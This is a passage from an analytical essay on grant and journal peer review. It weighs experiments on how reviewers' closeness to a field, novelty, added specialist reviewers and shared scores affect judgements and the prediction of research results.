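where a is a constant for each proposal and b is a constant for each reviewer. A good proposal has a high a whoever reads it, and a harsh reviewer has a low b whatever they read. With 14 reviewers per proposal and 15 proposals per reviewer, the model can estimate both, and β then shows whether reviewers depart from their usual severity when a proposal is close to their own work. Random assignment matters because it prevents anyone from steering particular proposals towards reviewers who would like or dislike them.

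### Lower scores from nearer reviewers

The most distant reviewer would score a proposal an estimated 0.86 points (β) higher than the nearest one, with a standard error of 0.33 and a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points. In a simpler comparison, reviewers who had never published on the disease area scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. This supports the claim by some fellowship panellists that they were hardest on their own field.

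The full-point difference that Boudreau and colleagues call strikingly large is between the two extremes of distance. A proposal's nearest reviewer was on average at the 13th percentile of distance, and a typical reviewer was at the 50th. Replacing a typical reviewer with the nearest one would therefore lower the expected score by about a third of a point. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 points even after allowing for the proposal and the reviewer. Distance matters in a close competition, but it explains little of the disagreement between reviewers.

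The team also ranked the proposals by the score of the nearest reviewer alone, which moved them an average of 32 places out of 150 from their ranks in the full average. This shift is no evidence that specialists see something different, because any single reviewer's ranking would also differ widely from the full average. If one review has a reliability of 0.2 to 0.25, as at several of the funders in the earlier comparison, and scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen reviewer's ranking should differ from the ranking by the average of 14 reviewers by about 33 places.

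The team ran a better test of that by adjusting the nearest reviewers' scores for personal severity and distance, which should remove some of the noise. If these reviewers had differed from the group only because of noise, the adjustment should have brought the two rankings closer together. Among the best proposals the rankings moved further apart, which suggests that specialists noticed differences that the others missed. But the team had no independent measure of quality, so the test cannot show that the specialists were right.

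A footnote reports that, among reviewers who had not published on the disease area, those with a co-author in it gave the same scores on average as those with no link at all. This bears on interactional expertise, because if conversation with practitioners makes people judge as practitioners do, reviewers who could talk to a co-author in the area might have been a little harsher than complete outsiders. But sharing one paper, perhaps on another subject, involves far less contact than Collins's years among physicists, and the two groups could have judged individual proposals differently while giving the same average scores. The distance measure also counts only publications, so it would class a reviewer who was fluent in the field but had never published in it as an outsider.

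### Why specialists might be harsher

Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more in a proposal. Its promise is usually clear from the opening pages, while its weaknesses are often technical, so extra knowledge reveals more faults than merits. The table compares this explanation with the main alternatives.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the scores showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers promote their own field | Near reviewers give higher scores | They gave lower scores |
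| Reviewers hold back competitors | Near reviewers give lower scores, above all to the closest or most novel work | Scores fell steadily with closeness, with no extra drop for the closest work and no detectable difference for novel work |
| Ignorance only adds noise | Distant reviewers' scores vary more around the same average | They varied about as much around a higher average |
| Uncertain reviewers play safe | Distant reviewers give lower scores | They gave higher scores |
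| Specialists see more flaws | Scores fall steadily as reviewers get closer | They did |

The effect is in the opposite direction from favouritism, which is good evidence against that explanation. The evidence against rivalry is weaker. The team looked for a stronger effect on novel proposals, which would threaten a competitor most, and found none, but the standard error was more than a full point on the ten-point scale, so they could have missed a substantial effect. They also found no difference between senior and junior reviewers or between men and women. Rivalry is still unlikely, because the slope was much the same for nearly all the reviewers, most of whom had never published on the disease area and had little to fear from an anonymous six-page idea about it.

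Courtesy is harder to rule out. Lamont's panellists said they were kinder to proposals they could not judge, and distant reviewers who behaved this way would produce the same steady slope in scores. They would suspect a flaw but give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, whereas under the other explanation they would miss the flaw. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the faults that near and distant reviewers listed, but the team's case rests on scores.

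All the reviewers were also accomplished medical researchers at one institution. Boudreau and colleagues say that the distances they studied resemble those within a broad field, not between fields, and that they did not study lay people. The slope may be different for a physicist or a historian reading the same proposals.

### The most novel proposals

The team measured novelty with the same vocabulary. A proposal with 12 terms contains 66 pairs, and its novelty is the share of those pairs that had never appeared together on any of the 21 million papers in PubMed, the library's database. This method identifies unusual combinations but doesn't measure whether they are good ideas.

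Reviewers scored the most novel proposal an estimated 2.7 to 3.1 points lower than the least novel, depending on the statistical controls. The penalty came almost entirely from the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel proposals a little more novelty raised scores. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that everyone, specialist or not, interprets a new idea through what they already know and so misjudges ideas outside that knowledge. Near and distant reviewers seemed to penalise novelty about equally, although this result comes from the same imprecise test as before.

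This result deserves much less confidence than the one on distance. Nobody can assign novelty at random, because it is part of the proposal. The proposal constant also absorbs it, so the team had to replace that constant with controls such as the applicant's publications, the topic and the number of figures. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs. At 14 reviewers per proposal, that is about 49 proposals, and the most novel fifth may be only ten or so. Without any controls, the penalty shrinks to a quarter of a point and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The team considers the larger figure more accurate because adding controls generally made the estimate more negative. That may be correct, but it relies on the controls in a way that the distance result does not, because distance was randomly assigned.

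Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) had analysed the same competition in *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*. They described the novelty penalty as uniform, at about seven places in the ranking for each standard deviation of novelty, and reported that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of it. In the 2016 paper, the penalty instead falls on the most novel fifth of proposals. That paper also includes the caveat that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case reviewers were right to mark them down.

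### Expertise that reviewers rate themselves

Random assignment and anonymous proposals are unusual in peer review. Gallo and colleagues looked for the distance effect in ordinary review, using 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences handled between 2009 and 2012. Reviewers knew who the applicants were, scored merit from 1 (best) to 5, and rated their own expertise on a similar scale. An expertise rating between 1 and 2 meant the application fell in the reviewer's specific area of active research. A rating in the threes meant it was related to the reviewer's work but outside their general area, and that they had little or no contact with people doing such research.

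More expert reviewers were again harsher, with a gap of 0.84 points between the most and least expert. As before, this gap exaggerates the usual difference, because the institute had recruited people who knew the subject. Ninety per cent of reviewers rated their expertise at 2.0 or better, and only 39 reviews came from people who rated theirs at 3.0 or worse. One standard deviation of expertise changed the score by about 0.15 points.

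The self-ratings also create a problem that the random experiment avoided, because people who readily call themselves experts may also readily criticise. Most of the 1,044 reviewers judged a single application, so Gallo and colleagues could not rule this out by comparing a reviewer's scores on work near to and far from their specialty. The study is therefore weak evidence on its own, but it makes it less likely that the 2016 result was peculiar to one medical school. Research on NIH committees, however, seems to show that members favour work close to their own.

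Knowing the applicant's name did seem to matter. Expertise affected senior reviewers' scores less than junior reviewers', and it affected the scores given to senior applicants less than those given to junior applicants. The 2016 team had found no such difference by reviewers' seniority when names were hidden. Gallo and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers temper their criticism of a method with what they know of the applicant's record. If so, specialists forgive a weakness more readily when the applicant is established. They could be judging soundly who will fix the problem, or they could be letting the applicant's record override their own reading of the proposal.

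### Adding a statistician or a librarian

Editors can add a specialist to their usual reviewers, though they seldom want to replace those reviewers with random ones. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of this at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish weekly medical journal. The journal sent every paper to two clinical reviewers and a randomly chosen half to a statistical reviewer as well. It separately randomised whether it suggested a reporting checklist to the clinical reviewers. Two assessors who did not know which papers had been assigned the statistical reviewer or the checklist then scored the first and last versions on 36 items, such as whether the paper described its sample clearly. Total scores could range from 36 to 180, and first versions averaged 84.5.

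| Reviewers | Average improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 4.5 |
| Two clinicians with a checklist | 4.7 |
| Two clinicians and a statistical reviewer | 9.1 |
| Two clinicians with a checklist and a statistical reviewer | 11.3 |

Across the 115 papers in the analysis, adding the statistical reviewer raised the improvement by 5.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). This slightly more than doubled the usual improvement of about 4.6 points, but 5.5 points is only 4 per cent of the scale's length. The scale also measures how well a paper reports its research, so a study with wrong conclusions can still score well. The checklist had no clear effect. An earlier trial of 43 papers at the same journal had found a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review of biomedical journals* (Bruce, Chauvin and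 colleagues, 2016) pooled the two trials and found an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations, but both trials were run by the same team at the same journal.

Of the 39 statistical reviewers, only 21 had degrees in statistics, mathematics or engineering; the rest came from medicine, biology or psychology and had moved into methods. Many of them could not have run the clinical study they were reviewing, but they practised one part of what it required. Collins and Evans describe this kind of partial expertise as technical referred expertise, and an editor can use it without finding a specialist in the disease.

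Cobo and colleagues acknowledge that their trial cannot show that the statistical knowledge made the difference, because the papers sent to a statistical specialist also had three reviewers instead of two. The largest gains were in quantitative methods, clarity of reporting and study design, which suggests that the specialist's knowledge helped. But the papers also improved in organisation and style, as they might have after any third reviewer's comments.

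A larger trial with a more surprising result has the same problem. Rethlefsen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types*, studied papers that survey all the existing research on a medical question. These papers depend on a thorough literature search, which librarians know how to conduct. *The BMJ* and two sister journals randomly assigned 400 such papers to their usual reviewers alone or to the usual reviewers plus a librarian. *Librarian and Information Specialist Perceptions of Peer Reviewing Systematic Reviews*, by Rethlefsen, Price and Schroter, reports that the librarians received the standard invitation and did not know they were in a trial.

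The librarians made no detectable difference to the searches in the revised papers. Adequate reporting was 4.4 percentage points more common in their group, but the confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 10.7. The rejection rate was 13.8 points higher in the librarians' group (3.9 to 23.8), with 98 papers rejected against 70 in the other. Rethlefsen and colleagues conclude that inviting librarians did not improve the searches and may have contributed to the rejections.

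Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, instead regards the rejections as the main finding. He points out that the assessors scored only papers that reached revision. If librarians exposed the worst searches and editors rejected those papers, the remaining papers in the two groups were no longer comparable. He is right that this spoils the comparison, but losing its worst papers should have made the librarians' group look better, so the lack of improvement is harder to explain.

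The extra rejections may not reflect any knowledge of literature searching. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of raising an objection that gets a paper rejected. Then 36 per cent of papers would be rejected with two reviewers (1 − 0.8²) and 49 per cent with three (1 − 0.8³). The actual rates were about 35 and 49 per cent. The match is partly luck, since the 20 per cent is invented and about a fifth of the papers meant for a librarian never got one, but it shows that a third reviewer of any kind could produce an effect of this size. A trial could settle the question by giving the comparison group an extra clinical reviewer, but none of these trials did.

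### Showing reviewers other people's scores

Who reviews a proposal also affects the other reviewers if they see one another's scores. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in two grant competitions at Harvard Medical School. In one, 277 reviewers scored 47 proposals on computing and health, and in the other, 92 scored 50 proposals on the microbiome, the microbes that live in the body. After reviewers had submitted their scores, the organisers showed them an invented range, such as "2–5" or "7–9", and presented it as other reviewers' scores. Reviewers could then change their own scores.

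Reviewers shown lower invented scores reduced their own by an average of 0.75 points, and those shown higher ones raised theirs by 0.43. Only 2 of 761 scores moved away from the invented range. In a small comparison group that saw only their own scores again, nobody changed a score. Boudreau describes the convergence as nearly universal, but the averages suggest otherwise. If reviewers changed their scores by whole points, at least a quarter of those shown lower scores and more than half of those shown higher ones must have kept their original scores.

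Even so, the reviewers gave way to invented ranges that carried no information about the proposals. In a real panel, reviewers at least hear a reason and know who is giving it, so giving way may be sensible deference to expertise. Some of the agreement that panels reach after announcing scores probably also comes from reviewers giving way to a number, and it can make separate panels less consistent with each other. In the Finnish experiment with two parallel panels, the panels' scores differed by at least two points on 26 per cent of proposals after discussion. Boudreau notes that this would have happened on only 14 per cent if each panel had averaged its two reviewers' original scores.

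Lane and colleagues also conclude that sharing scores works against novel projects. They reason that reviewers respond more to bad news than to good, and that a novel project gives critics more to object to. Both steps are doubtful. Reviewers who have already given a high score have little room to raise it, so scores would fall more than they rose even if reviewers gave bad news no extra weight. Among reviewers who started with a middle score of 4, 5 or 6, the movements were 0.62 down and 0.56 up, a difference well within chance. Boudreau adds that the team could have checked directly whether low scores hurt novel proposals more than others.

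### Fifty-two experiments

Boudreau's survey covers 52 published experiments run within working peer review systems. About 18 concern hiding the author's identity, and only a handful vary who reviews.

Reviewers' behaviour is easier to change than their decisions. At the *Journal of Public Economics*, cutting the deadline from six weeks to four reduced the median review time from 48 days to 36, and adding a $100 payment for meeting the deadline reduced it to 27. Neither change affected what referees recommended. Training and mentoring reviewers at a journal of emergency medicine made no measurable difference to the quality of their reports.

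Boudreau's second conclusion is that judgements respond most to who the reviewer is and what they know. The best evidence is the 2016 experiment, which he co-authored. The trials with added specialists support the conclusion only if the specialists' knowledge, and not their number, produced the effect. The score-sharing experiment fits this conclusion poorly, because an invented range of scores moved reviewers' scores by about as much as the entire span of intellectual distance did. A safer conclusion is that choosing different reviewers changes the verdict more than paying, training or hurrying the same ones.

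Third, peer review filters out bad work more reliably than it ranks good work. In one experiment, reviewers found only a minority of the errors that researchers had planted in a fake manuscript, but just 15 of 203 recommended accepting it. In another, reviewers reported about two of eight planted errors. Reviewers can evidently sense that a paper is poor without finding most of its flaws. They also agree little about the best grant applications and more across the full range, which fits the same pattern, though Boudreau acknowledges that the way scoring scales work may produce part of it.

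He explains the difference by the knowledge each task needs. Rejecting a paper with no control group takes standards that most scientists share, while choosing between two excellent proposals at the edge of a field takes knowledge that few people have, and those few may disagree. If he is right, a reviewer from the next specialty can do much of the filtering as well as a specialist. The experiments did not test this, because the only one that compared specialists with outsiders did not plant errors for them to find.

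## Whether specialists predict results better

A specialist who gives a proposal a low score may have seen a real flaw or may just be severe, and scores alone don't show which. Some researchers have therefore compared scores with what the work later produced. The degree to which the two match is called predictive validity, and studies of it mostly measure results by counting publications and citations.

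According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), experts in citation analysis think citations capture only one aspect of quality, research impact, and may capture even that imperfectly. A mediocre paper with a useful method can collect more citations than a careful study that rules out a popular theory, and researchers cite famous colleagues partly for their fame. A reviewer who predicts citations well has predicted how a field will receive the work, even if the field misjudges it.

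### Panel scores and later citations

NIH converts each application's score into a percentile, which ranks it against others from the same study section (lower is better). Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the output of more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better percentiles produced more publications and citations, even among applicants with similar records whom the same study section judged in the same year. Grants with percentiles ten points worse had about 15 per cent fewer citations.

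In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data and took a much less favourable view of the scores. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the percentile accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. When one grant was picked from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better percentile only 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17 per cent produced no citations.

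These results conflict less than they seem to. In Fang and colleagues' data, each one-point improvement in percentile went with 9.6 more citations on average. Grants at the 5th percentile therefore averaged about 96 more citations than grants at the 15th, which is a lot when half of all the grants received fewer than 128. But citations vary so widely among grants with the same percentile that the percentile predicts any one grant's citations poorly. A funder choosing thousands of grants therefore gains by following the scores, but an applicant who narrowly misses out has good reason to suspect bad luck. Part of the 96-citation difference may be spurious, because Fang and colleagues could not adjust for award year, and newer grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations per paper.

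Disagreement among reviewers explains some of the weakness. If R is the reliability of a panel's score, and a proposal's true score is again the average from an unlimited number of reviewers, then

correlation of score with citations = √R × correlation of true score with citations.

Fang and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of about 0.09 between review scores and citations. In the Wisconsin experiments, where NIH had eventually funded every application, three reviewers' scores had a reliability of about 0.2. Dividing 0.09 by the square root of 0.2, to correct for reviewers' unreliability, gives a correlation of 0.2. So even the average score of an unlimited number of reviewers would probably have predicted citations poorly among applications this good.

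Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20 per cent of applications and let NIH choose among them at random. This would save a great deal of work. But if NIH could fund only half of that group, their own slope suggests that a lottery would yield roughly 45 fewer citations per grant than choosing by score, with the same caveat about years.

### Information and bias at NIH

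A panel could predict results poorly on average even if the members who know each subject judge well. Li (2017) tested this in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, using applications for the R01, NIH's main research grant. The working paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains the method in full and covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. Li counted a committee member as close to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

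Rejected applications have no grant-funded results to count, but R01 applicants need so much preliminary work that it is usually "advanced enough that they publish it anyway", Li told Kellogg Insight in *When the Experts Are Biased*. Li therefore measured an application's quality by the citations to papers that the applicant had published within a year of the review and whose wording matched the application's title. Receiving a grant did not appear to raise this measure. NIH's institutes have different budgets, so some fund applications that others would reject with the same score, and the funded applications did no better on the measure than the rejected ones.

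The other problem is that reviewers cite good scientists more often, so closeness partly reflects quality. To deal with this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, since they typically write first assessments of eight to ten applications per meeting and temporary members write one or two. The two groups are much alike as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

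Leaving out the controls, the model is

chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness).

If committees favour applicants close to their influential members regardless of the quality of the work, c will be positive. If those members also help the committee tell good work from bad, d will be positive, because the quality of the work will then affect an applicant's chances more when those members know the applicant.

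Li found that committees favoured applicants whose work their permanent members had cited, but were also more responsive to the quality of those applicants' work. An applicant's average chance of funding was about 21 per cent. Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised that chance by 0.5 percentage points regardless of quality, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. Li attributes this to bias. Every 100 citations, a measure of quality, added 0.67 points if no permanent member had cited the applicant and 1.09 points if at least one had, which makes committees over 50 per cent more responsive to quality in the second case.

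To find the net effect, Li worked out which applications would have won if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded work would have produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a loss of around 3 per cent for the published version. Its abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, which is a fair description of such a small gain. Li warned the association that favouring insiders could also discourage newcomers from entering a field, an effect that citation counts would not capture.

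A second analysis compared applications from the same person at different meetings. When no reviewer had cited the applicant, the quality of the application made essentially no difference to its chances. Apparently, committees of accomplished biologists could recognise a strong applicant, but could tell which of that applicant's proposals was stronger only if a member knew the work.

Li's measure covers research that was mostly finished when the committee met, so it tests whether reviewers recognised good work already under way more than whether they predicted what a grant would produce. It is also crude, because at least three-quarters of applications scored zero in the published version, which matched papers more strictly.

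### Specialists at the Novo Nordisk Foundation

NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, so Li could analyse only the scores and decisions of whole committees. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder of mostly medical research, keeps its reviewers' individual scores. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) used 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted to the foundation between 2012 and 2018. The 72 reviewers belonged to standing committees and scored proposals separately before meeting. For the funded proposals, Franzoni and colleagues counted the publications that acknowledged the grant, their citations, and their mentions in the press, policy documents and social media, up to the end of 2023.

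Franzoni and colleagues measured expertise with a language model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. They took the cosine between the list for a proposal's title and summary and the list for the reviewer's published titles and abstracts, as in the seed-grant experiment but with whole texts instead of index terms. One endocrinologist scored 0.41 on a proposal about neuronal activity in brain disorders, 0.78 on one about colorectal cancer and 0.93 on one about pre-diabetes in obese patients. The researchers called a reviewer an expert on a proposal if the cosine was at least 0.829, as it was in a quarter of the evaluations. The endocrinologist scored exactly 0.829 on a proposal about gut microbes and metabolism.

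Only 15 per cent of the evaluations concerned proposals that the foundation funded, and this distorts any simple comparison. Among funded proposals, those that non-specialists scored worst went on to produce more publications than those they scored best. The non-specialists' scores could still have been sound, because a committee that funds a proposal despite a bad score has usually seen some other strength, such as a colleague's enthusiasm or an outstanding applicant, that also helps the project later. Proposals with equally bad scores and no such strength were not funded, so the comparison leaves them out.

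Franzoni and colleagues corrected for this with a two-stage method devised by the economist James Heckman. The first stage uses all the evaluations, funded or not, to estimate each proposal's chance of funding. The second predicts the results of funded projects from

result = a + b × score + c × λ,

where λ measures how surprising it was that the proposal won. It is 0.19 for a proposal with a 90 per cent chance, 0.80 for one with a 50 per cent chance and 1.75 for one with a 10 per cent chance. If the hidden strengths that win funding also improve results, c will be positive, as it was here, and b then shows what the score itself predicts.

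The correction works best with a variable that affects the chance of funding but not the research. Franzoni and colleagues chose the reviewer's workload, which ranged from 1 to 189 applications a month. Nobody can prove that workload meets this condition. For instance, reviewers were busier during competitive calls and calls for larger grants, though the model allows for both. But Franzoni and colleagues also report that specialists predicted better than other reviewers even without the correction, so that difference does not depend on it.

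With the correction, the scores of all reviewers combined barely predicted results, but specialists' scores did predict them. When a specialist placed a proposal one fifth lower in the ranking, the project produced about 18 per cent fewer publications and 46 per cent fewer citations. (Franzoni and colleagues give 63 per cent for citations, but they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage.) The scores of all other reviewers combined had no statistically detectable relation to results.

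Eminence did not make up for working in a different specialty. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on funding, but their scores predicted results no better than other reviewers' scores did. A committee that defers to its most distinguished member is therefore using eminence as a proxy for accuracy, at least when that member works in another specialty.

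Franzoni and colleagues conclude that non-specialists' scores do not predict results, but this conclusion depends on treating three-quarters of the evaluations as one group. The next table uses their more detailed model, converted to percentages in the same way. It shows how a funded project's results change when a reviewer places the proposal one fifth lower.

| Similarity of reviewer's papers to the proposal | Publications | Citations |
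|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +3% | +1% |
| Second quarter | −13% | −26% |
| Third quarter | −7% | −20% |
| Highest quarter | −21% | −51% |

Scores from the lowest quarter of reviewers by similarity did not predict results, and those from the highest quarter predicted them best. Scores from the reviewers in between seem to have had some predictive value, although the estimates for the third quarter are not clearly different from those for the lowest. In another version of the model, which treats similarity as a continuous scale, reviewers of average similarity also made useful predictions. The evidence fits a gradual decline in judgement with distance from the reviewer's specialty better than a sharp division between specialists and everyone else.

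### Accurate criticism and mistaken enthusiasm

Franzoni and colleagues also measured how far each score was from the proposal's actual result. They divided scores and results into fifths and counted the steps between them, so a proposal scored in the top fifth that finished in the bottom fifth had an error of four. Specialists made smaller errors than other reviewers when they gave bad scores and larger errors when they gave the best scores.

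There is little evidence that specialists are right when they say no. Only 14 of their evaluations of funded proposals fell in the worst two fifths, and only six in the worst fifth. The foundation had overruled the specialist in each of these cases. For the six, the average error on citations was 0.8 places, compared with 2.1 for other reviewers who had given equally bad scores. These data cannot show whether specialists were equally good at spotting hopeless proposals that the foundation rejected.

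There is much more evidence on high ratings. Specialists placed funded proposals in the top quintile 413 times, and those projects ended up an average of 2.2 quintiles lower on citations. For other reviewers, the average was 2.0. If top ratings were unrelated to later citations, the gap would be equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 quintiles, and would also average 2.0. So within the funded group, top ratings were almost no help in predicting a project's citation rank, whoever gave them.

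Some of this error was unavoidable. Specialists gave top scores to 61 per cent of the funded proposals they evaluated, and other reviewers to 45 per cent, but only about a fifth of projects can finish in the top fifth. Because specialists gave more top scores, their average error was bound to be larger. But they may also have overrated their own areas. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that specialists may exaggerate their field's importance, believe too readily in results they expect, or deliberately promote their field. They found no sign that specialists preferred novel and therefore riskier work.

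The foundation also chose reviewers partly for their expertise, and specialists may have received proposals whose results were easier to predict. Franzoni (2025), in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, registered a randomised trial to address this. Each participating biomedical scientist is competent to assess at least one proposal close to their work and one further away. They are randomly assigned one of these and predict what the project produced. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, reported that the trial was under way and would run until mid-March 2026.

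Studies of forecasting generally find that knowing the topic gives forecasters little or no advantage. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) collected forecasts of the results of 100 social science projects and found that expertise in the field did not improve accuracy. Greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy. But forecasters need no special training to understand a question such as how much a payment will raise school attendance, whereas people outside the field may struggle to follow a biomedical proposal.

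### Harsher in some studies, kinder in others

In the seed-grant experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to work close to their own, but at NIH and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, applicants did better when their work was close to the reviewers'. The four studies on this question differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Applicants' names | What made a reviewer close | Reviewer's task | Effect of closeness |
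|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Hidden | Shared index terms | Score 15 random proposals alone | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Visible | Reviewer's own rating | Usually score one application | Lower scores |
| Li | Visible | Had cited the applicant | Sit on a standing committee | Better chance of funding |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Visible | Similar text | Score for a standing committee | Better scores |

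Anonymity probably helps explain why reviewers are harsher on work they know well, because they can't favour a friend or ally whose name they don't know. But Gallo and colleagues' reviewers knew the names and were still harsher on such work.

How a study defines closeness also matters. Two people who study the same protein but belong to rival schools would count as close on an index of topics. Li counts reviewers as close only if they have cited the applicant's work. Some citations are hostile, but a reviewer who has built on someone's results has a reason to think well of the next proposal. Li's reviewers are therefore more likely than Boudreau's to share the applicant's school of thought, which is where cognitive particularism would appear. This cannot explain the Novo Nordisk scores, because Franzoni and colleagues measured closeness by topic.

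The two studies that found specialists favouring their own area both looked at standing committees. Members serve for years, often as the only representative of their area, and divide a budget between that area and others. When a proposal close to their own work wins, their subject gains money and attention. Reviewers who judge a single application, or a batch of anonymous ideas for seed grants, have little to gain for their field. This is the most plausible reason for the difference in results, but the four studies differ in too many other ways to establish it. The favour in the Novo Nordisk scores was slight, at about a sixth of a fifth-sized step, and specialists there may have received better proposals.

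On a committee, a specialist can also change other members' minds, which can't happen when separate scores are averaged. Li could see the whole committee's score for an application and whether NIH funded it, but not the score from the member whose own work was close to it. Most applications fail, so a typical one needs someone to persuade the committee that it should be funded. A specialist may do this by answering colleagues' doubts, even without scoring the application higher than they did. A specialist's opposition makes less difference, because the application was likely to fail anyway.

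Li's own theory allows for this. It predicts that a committee will fund more applications on a specialist's word when it trusts the specialist's information more, even if the specialist is impartial. The statistical model is supposed to separate this effect from bias, but it assumes that the effects of quality are linear, so some of the 0.5 points that Li calls bias could come from persuasive advice. The studies therefore do not contradict one another, because a reviewer can be harsh in writing and still help applicants in the committee meeting.

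### Whether fluency would have been enough

The Novo Nordisk results seem to contradict Collins and Evans's claim that people who can talk about a specialty judge it as well as people who practise it. If the claim is right, reviewers who have never published on a topic should still be able to predict which projects will succeed. The foundation's reviewers were internationally recognised scientists with referred expertise from careers in biomedicine, and they heard specialists discuss proposals at every meeting. Yet their scores for the proposals furthest from their own work had no predictive value. On this reading, good judgement depends on doing research in the area, and being able to talk about it is not enough.

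Low text similarity mostly identifies reviewers who have neither fluency in a topic nor practice in it, but this argument needs it to identify reviewers who have fluency alone. An endocrinologist with a cosine of 0.41 on a proposal about neurons in brain disorders has probably never worked on the subject and probably can't hold a technical conversation about it either. The useless scores in the lowest quarter therefore come from reviewers who lack both kinds of expertise. Reviewers in the most similar quarter have both, because people who publish on a topic also talk about it with colleagues, so the comparison cannot show which kind made their scores better.

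Like the distance measure in the seed-grant experiment, text similarity fails to identify people who are fluent in a field but have never published in it. It can also overstate expertise. Collins, a sociologist, might get a high similarity score for a proposal to detect gravitational waves because he has published a great deal about their detection. The 72 reviewers made an average of 231 evaluations each, and some may have become fluent in neighbouring specialties along the way. Franzoni and colleagues could test for this by checking whether members scored distant topics better the longer they served, but they do not report such a test.

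Their own explanation of what specialists know suggests that fluency could account for much of it. They imagine a proposal that claims to use the best available method for a difficult problem. A reviewer who doesn't understand the method has to take the claim on trust. One who understands the method but not the field can tell whether it would work, but not whether other groups have already tried something better. Only a reviewer who knows both can judge the claim. What other groups are trying, and what has failed without being publicized, is the kind of thing Collins says people learn in conversation.

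If anything, Li's evidence suggests that fluency in a field matters more than the ability to do its research. Citing an applicant's work shows that a reviewer has read it and found it relevant, but not that the reviewer could have done it, since reviewers often cite methods and results from neighbouring specialties. Committees were much better at recognising quality when an influential member had cited the applicant's work. Most of those members presumably also did similar research, so the result doesn't prove that familiarity alone was responsible.

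Both studies also use citations to measure how well reviewers judge, and predicting citations should suit a fluent outsider. Collins knew from the gravitational-wave physicists what they thought of Weber's 1996 paper, so he could have predicted that few of them would cite it. Practical experience in the field would help more in predicting whether an experiment will work or whether its result can be replicated.

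These data are therefore strong evidence against giving a proposal to any good scientist who is available, but only weak evidence against relying on judges who are fluent in the field without doing research themselves. A fair test would still need such judges and a record of how their choices turned out. Professional journal editors and some programme officers come closer to being such judges than any of the reviewers here.

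## Journal editors and programme officers

A full-time editor at a large journal typically has a doctorate or a medical degree and has given up research. A programme officer at a funding agency may have left research permanently or for only a few years. Both handle work from many specialties they never practised. They spend their days reading manuscripts, going to conferences and talking to researchers, which is roughly how Collins learned gravitational-wave physics. His fluency later went out of date, but theirs should stay current because they keep doing these things.

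Collins and colleagues are wary of giving special interactional experts the power to decide, for the same reason that Collins thought LIGO's decisions should stay with its scientists. They can imagine a person with no practical expertise contributing creditably to a committee on the future of a technical field, but they expect this to be rare. They set managers aside as "a more complicated case".

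### Running a science one has never practised

Collins had already examined managers with Gary Sanders, a physicist who helped to run LIGO and then a project to build a giant telescope. In *They Give You the Keys and Say "Drive It!"*, Collins and Sanders (2007) ask how the director of a large project can make technical decisions that its scientists have to respect, without ever having contributed to their specialties. Drawing on interviews with two directors, they argue that directors do this by combining interactional and referred expertise.

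Interactional expertise and referred expertise help with different questions. If a particle physicist takes over a telescope project and the engineers are arguing about how to support the mirror, the physicist needs interactional expertise to follow the argument. Experience with particle detectors won't replace it. Referred expertise helps the physicist judge other things, such as how far to trust a schedule or whether a team has tested a prototype enough.

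An editor with a doctorate in cell biology has a similar mixture of first-hand and second-hand knowledge when handling a paper on immunology. The editor knows from laboratory work what a missing control looks like, and may have learned from immunologists which claims they currently doubt. But editors have a harder time learning from their mistakes, because they may give a manuscript a few minutes and never hear of it again, whereas a director spends years with one group of engineers and eventually finds out whether the mirror works.

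### Three decisions that editors make alone

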